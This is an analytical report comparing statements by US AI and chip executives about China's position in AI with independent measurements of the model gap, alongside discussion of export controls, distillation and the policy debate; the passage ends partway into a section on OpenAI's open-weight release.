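# What US AI lab and chip executives say about China's standing in AI

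## What does it mean for China to be ahead or behind in AI, and what do independent measurements show?

American companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and Chinese companies are their closest rivals. Since January 2025, the heads of the leading Western AI companies and of the chip maker Nvidia have said publicly how far behind they think China is. Their estimates include "nanoseconds", about six months, and seven to ten months, and one of them has said China is "going to win".

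All five of the executives have a commercial interest in the question.

- Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models and keeps their weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) to itself. Cheap Chinese models compete for its customers, and rules that slow Chinese labs help it.
- Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI labs and to the US military, and left in June 2025 to lead AI development at Meta. Scale gained from government spending on a contest with China; Meta's models compete with Chinese ones directly.
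- Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, which has its headquarters in London. Google sells models and cloud computing and designs AI chips of its own.
- Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which has to raise very large sums for data centres and wants Washington's help in building them.
- Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and ran it until he resigned in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia makes the chips that US rules keep out of China, so a stricter rule usually costs it sales.

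The executives' answers conflict less than they seem to, because the speakers are often ranking different things. Some may mean the single best model, while others may mean open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run them. In December 2026, China was behind the US on the best overall model but ahead on open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best Chinese open-weight model 93 days behind the leading closed American models and the best American open-weight model 177 days behind them.

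Other measures rank the two countries differently. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), credited the United States with 50 notable models to China's 30 and with far more private investment, while China led in robots and in publications, with 41% of the top papers. A speaker may also be thinking of chips, electricity, engineers, new research ideas, or how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI. Huang divides AI into layers for this reason and ranks the two countries on each.

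### How to compute a gap in months

Most published measurements compare models and express the gap as time. The tester finds the first American model that scored at least as high as a given Chinese model and counts the days between the two.

For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337 on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains to compare models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so Raschka gives the gap at release as 64 days.

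The choice of dates alone can change that figure considerably. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot had already unveiled the model on 23 October, and using that date gives a gap of 52 days. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when the next good open-weight model comes out.

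Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because the calculation uses only public release dates. If Anthropic had a 337-point model running internally two months before it released one, the gap between the two labs would have been about four months instead of two, unless Moonshot had held its own model back for just as long. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private, and outsiders don't have the dates to correct for it.

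The measured gap also depends on the benchmark, the set of test questions that produces the score. In spring 2026 DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released V4 Pro with test results that placed it level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, ran its own tests and found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both findings rest on real scores, but V4 Pro's standing varied by test. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96% on a university mathematics contest, but scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on a set of hacking challenges and 46% to 79% on an unpublished test of abstract reasoning. A test on which every strong model scores above 90% can no longer distinguish between them. This is a reason to be cautious about the AI Index's finding that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart.

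A gap in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluator METR on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. It put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If their task length doubled every 2.75 months instead, the same difference in ability would be a gap of only 2.2 months.

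### DeepSeek in January 2025, and the chip rules

The public argument about the gap grew quickly after DeepSeek released two open-weight models. V3, a general-purpose model, came out in late December 2024. R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025. On SemiAnalysis's composite of older benchmarks, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, then about seven months old, scored 95.5. Raschka calculated that R1 was 130 days behind the leading closed models.

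DeepSeek's reported costs drew more attention than its scores. It put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, calculated by multiplying some 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure included only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, but much of the news coverage treated it as the price of a frontier model. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed. Amodei published his own analysis of the cost within days.

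DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800, a chip that exists only because of US export controls, the rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The first of these rules, from 7 October 2022, aimed to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023). It stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with a slower connection between chips (400 gigabytes per second, down from 600), according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In 2023 the Commerce Department restricted those chips too by setting limits on total performance and performance density. Nvidia then released the H20, which has fewer cores but suits inference, the running of finished models for users. In 2024 the US added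 controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.

Since then, the US has both tightened and loosened its export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant partly to stop Chinese firms from getting computing power through third countries, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a special licence to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. In July Huang said deliveries would resume after an agreement with the administration (Caixin Global, 2025), and in August the government approved the sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump went further and offered China the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip, for a 25% payment. A January 2026 rule replaced the near-automatic refusal of H200 licences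 with case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The latest export rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because restricted chips could be diverted to China through smuggling or intermediaries.

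### The independent estimates

As of December 2026, the measured gap is roughly three to four months on broad sets of tests, and roughly six to eight months on hacking and on some tests that developers cannot see in advance. Besides Raschka, Mozilla and CAISI, the main source is the research institute Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses the index to compare countries and, in Epoch AI (2026), to compare open models with closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* collects the institute's results on particular skills. The Decoder also reported estimates by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

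| Date of estimate | Source | What it compares with the closed or US frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 93 days |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight model (China's GLM-5.3), hacking | 6–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open models, length of task | About 4.4 months |
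| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026, Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| By July 2026 | UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
| Scores to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
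| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | About 3 months on average |

The widest disagreement among the general measures is between CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and the three or four months estimated by Raschka and Epoch. CAISI scores each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses the difference to calculate the model's chance of answering correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as good. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, two of which, hacking and abstract reasoning, have only one test each. V4 Pro did badly on those two tests, which together make up two-fifths of the result.

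CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. It is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules, and in 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that "American AI dominates" in a statement published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test. An analysis from outside government also supports its findings. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 8–10 months behind on the private ones and 4–6 months behind on the public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so public tests probably understate the gap somewhat.

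The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building web pages), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after Kimi K3's launch, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the best American models in cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results reflect what the models can do rather than what a customer would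 get from them.

The Decoder linked this unevenness to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's technology. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which a company can do without access to the stronger model's weights or its owner's agreement. It would help a lab follow the leader closely but would do much less to help it overtake. Kimi K3's scores are consistent with the accusation but don't prove it, because a lab that had put more effort into web coding than into hacking would get much the same results.

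Most of the trackers follow open-weight models, which serve as a proxy for China only because the best of them are Chinese. These trackers leave out closed Chinese models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 and claimed it could rival Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Alibaba did not release the weights, so Raschka's method does not cover the model. If the claim holds, the 93-day figure overstates how far China is behind the frontier.

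Estimates of the gap in months are also less precise than they look. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, at 145, with a margin of error from about 143 to 147. A score of 145 puts it below OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, but 147 would put it above o3 and nearly level with Grok 4, released in July. That difference would shorten the estimated gap by almost three months.

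This makes it hard to say whether China is catching up. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had shrunk from years to months and then, with the new Moonshot and Alibaba models of July 2026, seemingly to weeks. Raschka counted a gap of 95 days for Kimi K3 that month. UK AISI's range has fallen since early 2025, while Epoch's average gap for open-weight models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, a change too small to call a trend.

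## How far behind did Dario Amodei and Alexandr Wang put China after DeepSeek, and what have they said since?

In January 2025, Wang said that DeepSeek had roughly caught up with the best American models, referring to its reasoning model, R1. That month, Amodei said that V3, the general-purpose model DeepSeek built R1 on, had come close to American models seven to ten months older, but he largely agreed with Wang about R1.

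### Wang's claim of parity and the 50,000 chips

Wang spoke to CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2025, three days after R1 came out. In the transcript published by GoTranscript, he called DeepSeek's model "top performing or roughly on par with the best American models", comparing it with OpenAI's o1. He thought the US had been ahead for perhaps the previous decade. Also at Davos, Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the US was "probably a year-plus ahead in models", according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025).

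Wang's evidence was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by professors, which Scale released that day. No model, including R1 and o1, scored above 10%. Scores that low are weak evidence of how the two models compared on ordinary work.

Wang attributed part of DeepSeek's success to chips. He told CNBC his understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't talk about because US export controls ban their sale to China. Fortune (2025) named him among several experts who doubted DeepSeek's account of its resources.

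Wang gave no source for the number, and he probably had the type of chip wrong. Amodei had made the same claim in interviews and corrected it within days. He explained that the reports were of 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which included H100s as well as the H800s and H20s that Nvidia had made for legal sale to China. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that SemiAnalysis put the number of H100s at around 10,000. If that is right, Wang overstated the number of banned chips about fivefold. DeepSeek had confirmed none of these figures, and Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls.

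### What Amodei's seven to ten months measured

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind, based on when the companies trained their models, not when they released them. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote. DeepSeek had trained V3, which came close to Sonnet on some important tasks, in November and December 2024.

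He also wrote that Sonnet was still clearly ahead on many tests, especially real-world coding, so by his own account the full gap was somewhat longer than seven to ten months. The seven-to-ten-month figure still fits fairly well with Epoch AI's independent estimate that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3. He thought R1 essentially replicated o1, at a similar scale and with similar results. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek was only about four months behind on reasoning models. He expected it to be this close only temporarily.

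### Why Amodei called V3's low cost "on trend"

Amodei denied that V3's $5.6 million training run was a breakthrough in cost. His argument starts from three facts about how AI develops:

- **Scaling.** Models get steadily better as companies spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.
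- **Falling costs.** Better methods and hardware make any given level of ability cheaper. If efficiency doubles, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year. Companies put the savings into better models, so their total spending keeps rising.
- **A new stage of training.** From 2024, companies added reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems such as mathematics and coding and training rewards it for good answers. They were still spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million produced huge gains.

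The first two points are enough to work out what V3 should have cost. The American models he compared it with were up to a year old. With costs falling fourfold a year, a company should have been able to build an equally good model for a third or a quarter of the price. V3 wasn't equally good, however. Amodei put it about a factor of two lower on the scaling curve, which means that a model of its quality would have cost half as much to begin with. Using the fourfold figure:

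4 (a year of falling costs) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20–40 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as V3, a smaller gap than the trend predicted. He thought it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to achieve such a reduction.

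The conclusion depends on two numbers Amodei estimated and one he wouldn't disclose. In 2020 his team had measured the gain from better algorithms at 1.68 times a year. At that rate instead of fourfold, the expected saving would be only about 3.4 times, and V3 would be ahead of the trend. He chose a higher rate because the older one leaves out hardware and he believed progress had sped up since. But outsiders can't check the result without knowing what Sonnet cost.

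He also thought DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American labs. If it did have 50,000 Hopper chips, they cost about $1 billion, and he guessed that the big American labs had only two or three times as many.

The new stage of training, reinforcement learning, explains R1. Nobody was spending much on it yet, so any company with a strong general-purpose model could add it cheaply and match o1. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

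### The forecast that chips would decide

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive most likely in 2026–27. Building it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have that many chips, but it was unclear whether China would. If China did, both countries would have powerful AI. Otherwise, the US and its allies would be ahead for a while, perhaps permanently, because AI systems can help build better ones.

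Amodei argued that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He also wanted a ban on the H20. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese-made chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, too late to matter if the critical period ended by 2030.

So far, Chinese companies have kept up better than this forecast implied. By Raschka's measure, the gap was 130 days when R1 came out and 93 days in December 2026. Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (July 2026) described Moonshot as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese models are further behind on hacking, but the crossover point has lasted much longer than Amodei expected.

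However, those 93 days may represent a bigger difference in ability than the 130 did, because progress has sped up. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

His forecast also assumed strict enforcement, which didn't happen. Washington loosened its rules on chip sales in the second half of 2025 and largely allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad until November 2026. Those companies never faced the shortage he described, so the small gap neither refutes nor supports his claim that chips decide the race.

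A better test may come in 2027, now that the US has restricted renting too. If computing power is decisive and the US enforces the rule, the gap should grow. Enforcement is far from certain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, described US policy as still at a crossroads between robust enforcement and a transactional approach to China.

### How Anthropic explains a gap that stayed small

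In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them. He said whether it stayed there would depend on chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranked China second in AI and called it the country most likely to overtake the US, but did not say how many months behind it was. His main concern was what the Chinese government might do with powerful AI, such as reading everyone's communications or controlling swarms of armed drones.

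Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, put American models "at least several months ahead" and called such estimates uncertain. That agrees with the independent measurements. The company also cited an analysis that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If computing power decides the race, Nvidia's 25-fold advantage in 2026 should give the US a lead much longer than several months.

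Anthropic answers that Chinese labs don't have to rely on Huawei. It says they get smuggled Nvidia chips, rent others in data centres in Southeast Asia, and distil American models by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts and collecting the models' answers. Anthropic argued that if the US and its allies stopped all this, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The company didn't show how it arrived at that range, but Amodei's numbers from 2025 give a similar result. Anthropic cited an estimate that tighter controls would leave the US with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a lab with an eleventh of the computing power could train the same model about 21 months later (log 11 / log 4 = 1.73 years). This assumes that Chinese labs learn the cheaper methods as fast as American ones and divide their chips the same way. A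 Chinese lab that put a larger share of its chips into one model could catch up sooner.

Anthropic's explanation gives much more weight to renting chips and distillation than Amodei did in early 2025. He told ChinaTalk then that renting worried him less than chip sales because the US could cut off access at any time, though he said the US would eventually have to stop large-scale renting. He took no position on distillation and said he hadn't looked closely at the evidence that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI.

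By 2026 Anthropic was also citing press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asia on chips they couldn't legally import. In July it blamed unauthorised distillation for its Chinese rivals' rapid progress, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

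None of this shows how many months distillation saves a Chinese lab, and a lead of 12 to 24 months depends partly on that number. The explanation is also hard to disprove while enforcement is weak, because Anthropic can attribute any small gap to loopholes.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He noted that Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026–27 and that Anthropic was now writing about 2028. The objection is weak because Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which allows for their arrival in 2027.

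Ding's point about adoption is stronger. Electricity took decades to change how armies worked, and Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI spreads as slowly, a lead of a few months in models matters less, and the risk that export controls push China to build its own chip industry matters more. Anthropic expects faster adoption, at least in war, where it thinks a government could field a new AI capability within weeks. On distillation, Ding mostly questioned Anthropic's right to complain, given that it had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, but that doesn't make the accusation false.

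### Slowing down by the size of the lead

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. But he argued that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, according to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*.

In February 2025 Amodei imagined a two-year US lead over China, with six months of it spent on making AI safe. In September 2026 he wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but independent estimates put the lead at roughly three to eight months. His plan therefore needs a longer lead, an agreement with China, or both.

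Amodei urged Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated both positions, calling for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

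The Chinese government rejected the September proposal within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The commerce ministry called it proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

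Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a practical objection, asking what cooperation would look like if the US wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power. China would have to slow down while accepting rules designed to keep it behind. Amodei had told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the two countries would cooperate only if they saw compelling evidence that AI threatened them both.

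The plan also assumes that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. Amodei argued that Chinese projects would take risks American companies were carefully avoiding, and that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agreed that the US couldn't simply stop, but found the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei hadn't said which abilities China would have to lead in, by how much or for how long. Drones also need factories, minerals and engineers. If the US gained an overwhelming lead, China might attack Taiwan or American interests before that lead became permanent.

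Amodei made a fuller case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but for a much larger gap. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A three-month lead would matter that much only if it grew quickly, which could happen if AI systems begin to build their own successors. Amodei thinks this process has started. Much of his disagreement with Bauschard and Ding is about whether it will turn a short lead into a lasting one.

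### What each man stood to gain

Scale profited from American worry about China, and in the week of Wang's interview it said in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement that America must win the AI war. That is a reason to distrust Wang's claim that DeepSeek had caught up. But Amodei, who competed with DeepSeek and had good reason to play R1 down, also judged it about as good as o1. Nobody with a similar reason to play DeepSeek down has backed the chip count.

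Amodei's interests changed between 2025 and 2026. In January 2025, Anthropic benefited if customers and investors believed the threat from DeepSeek was exaggerated, and he told them it was. In 2026, Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and action against distillation, and describing Chinese labs as close behind and dependent on American technology helped its case. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, added that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public.

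Amodei (2025) had already argued for export controls in the *Wall Street Journal* on 6 January, before R1's success, so his support for them wasn't a reaction to it. He could still have had a commercial motive, since Anthropic had been following DeepSeek for over a year by then. But Anthropic has also given up some sales for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on its behalf.

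His estimates of the gap agree with those of people who have no commercial interest in the question. His own commercial interest is a better reason to doubt his claims that outsiders can't check, such as how much Chinese labs have gained from distillation and how far ahead the US would be without it.

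## How close do Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman think China is, and at what?

Hassabis and Altman both think American models are ahead of Chinese ones. In January 2026 Hassabis put the lead at about six months and said Chinese labs hadn't yet shown they could invent something that advanced the whole field. Altman has avoided giving a number. He told the US Senate in 2025 that the lead was small, and in October 2026 he called it a clear lead.

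### Hassabis on catching up

According to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*, Hassabis said in Paris on 9 February 2025 that DeepSeek's model was "probably the best work" he had seen from China. He praised its "extremely good engineering" and said it changed things "on a geopolitical scale", but he saw "no actual new scientific advance" in it, only known techniques.

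The next day he told Bloomberg Television that DeepSeek's cost figure was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because it seemed to cover only the final training run. He said DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve", which is close to Amodei's conclusion that V3's cost was on trend. He also said that DeepSeek seemed to have distilled some Western models, though he didn't say which, and that Google's Gemini delivered more performance for its cost (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). Google hadn't published what Gemini cost to train, so outsiders couldn't check the comparison.

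By January 2026 Hassabis was talking about several Chinese companies. He told CNBC that they might be only "a matter of months" behind, and pointed to Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models. He seems to have meant the size of the current gap, since CNBC's headline had Chinese models months behind and he told the Financial Times the same month that the lead was "six months or so", which is close to Epoch AI's long-run average. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) instead took him to mean that China would close the gap within months. He also called the Western response to DeepSeek an overreaction.

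Hassabis hadn't changed his view of Chinese invention. He told CNBC that Chinese labs had not shown they could innovate beyond the frontier. His example of such an innovation was the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most large language models use. He attributed the lack of similar breakthroughs in China more to "mindset" than to chips or talent, and he considered Chinese talent world-class.

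### Have Chinese labs invented anything at the frontier?

Few inventions from any country since 2017 would match the transformer, so a more useful test is whether a lab has published a new method that beat the best one publicly known and that other labs could build on. Chinese labs have produced several methods that might pass this test since the start of 2025.

One is DeepSeek's work on reasoning. Before it built R1, the company trained an experimental model called R1-Zero from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from about 16% to over 70%, and the model began checking its own work and spending longer on hard problems. *Nature* published the research in September 2025. OpenAI had reached this level first with o1 but had kept its method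 secret, so DeepSeek's contribution was to publish a method that anyone could follow.

DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed to process long texts. A standard transformer compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In February 2025 DeepSeek and academic collaborators published a method called native sparse attention, in which the model picks out the most relevant passages and makes detailed comparisons only with those. DeepSeek built a related method into its V3.2-Exp model that September and cut its prices by more than half. Researchers at OpenAI and Google had already published forms of sparse attention in 2019 and 2020.

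Moonshot worked on the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. In 2024 Keller Jordan, who later joined OpenAI, had introduced an optimiser called Muon and shown that it worked on small models. Moonshot adapted it to large ones and reported in February 2025 that it needed about half the computing power of the usual method. It then added a fix for instability in large training runs, and trained the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 without any of the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a run.

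These three innovations are real, so Hassabis's claim is wrong if it means that Chinese labs only copy. It is more defensible if it means that they haven't led the field. Each innovation built on an idea or a result from an American lab, and none put a Chinese model in the lead. No Chinese model led Epoch AI's index between 2023 and the end of 2025. Kimi K3 did rank first in one skill, front-end coding, in July 2026.

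The comparison is harder because the leading American labs now publish few of their methods, while Chinese labs publish many. Outsiders can judge Chinese inventions directly but have to guess at American ones from how well the models perform.

"Mindset" is the weakest part of his argument, because a shortage of chips would explain much of the same evidence. Sparse attention and Moonshot's optimiser both save computing power, which a lab short of chips would prioritise. Testing unproven ideas also uses up chips and often produces nothing. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American giants within three to five years. TechCentral.ie linked that estimate to the difference in computing infrastructure.

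DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has supported both explanations. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said the real gap between China and the US was the difference between imitation and originality, and that Chinese companies lacked the confidence to innovate. He also said DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

An older counterexample is residual connections, which researchers at Microsoft's lab in Beijing invented in 2015. These connections let engineers train much deeper neural networks, and the transformer uses them. Researchers working in China can clearly make fundamental advances, though Microsoft is an American company and Hassabis might credit its research culture for this one.

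### How much is it worth to invent something first?

Hassabis cares so much about invention because he thinks it may still be needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. At Davos in January 2026 he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" and listed gaps such as continuous learning and long-term memory, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. If he is right, a country that only follows will be behind when the breakthrough comes. Amodei told the same meeting that AI would do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. That forecast implies that today's methods are nearly enough, and that chips and engineering matter more than new ideas.

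Even a breakthrough might not keep a country ahead for long. DeepSeek caught up with o1 within months, without access to OpenAI's method. Similarly, Google's researchers invented the transformer, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT while DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning and Hassabis underrated language models, according to *DeepMind往事* (2026), a history of the lab on the Chinese news site Huxiu. By August 2026 Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, TechCentral reported in *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026).

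Google therefore looks better when labs are ranked by their inventions than by their current models, which is a reason for caution about how much weight Hassabis gives to invention. But it gives little reason to doubt his six-month estimate, which independent measurements support and which remains his latest widely reported one. He stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to focus on Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug company.

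### Altman's separate layers

Altman's position in 2025 was that the US led by a little in models and might be slower than China at other things. On 8 May, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how close China was. "It's hard to say how far ahead we are," he answered, "but I would say not a huge amount of time." He added that OpenAI, Google and other American companies had the best models in the world, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*

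Altman went further at a briefing for reporters in San Francisco that August. "I'm worried about China," he said. He said inference capacity was an area "where China probably can build faster", and treated research and products as separate layers. He didn't think it was as simple as which country was ahead, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat* (2025). Huang also divides AI into layers, but uses different ones.

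The case for China on inference rests mainly on electricity. Buntz (2025), in *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China as grid strains*, cited reports that China keeps 80–100% more generating capacity than it needs at peak times. In the US, a typical power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating.

China can build and power data centres quickly, but to fill them it must import chips or make far more of its own. By the estimate Anthropic cited, Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Altman's claim was more plausible in August 2025, just after Washington had approved H20 sales, than it is now that the US has also restricted renting chips abroad.

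At the same briefing, a reporter asked him whether he would be reassured if fewer AI chips reached China. "My instinct is that doesn't work," he said. He said the US might control the wrong thing, or China might build its own chip factories or find other workarounds. He offered no evidence for this. Amodei, by contrast, has made export controls the centre of his policy on China.

In February 2026 Altman told CNBC that the progress of Chinese technology companies was "remarkable", and that they were near the frontier in some fields and behind in others. DeepSeek's prices help explain why he would take them seriously. eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026) reported that DeepSeek charged $0.28 for a million tokens (word fragments) of input to its main model, while OpenAI charged $1.75, about six times as much.

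### Why OpenAI released gpt-oss

Chinese open-weight models worried Altman enough that he changed what OpenAI released. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 came out, he wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. He also expected OpenAI to have a smaller lead than in previous years.

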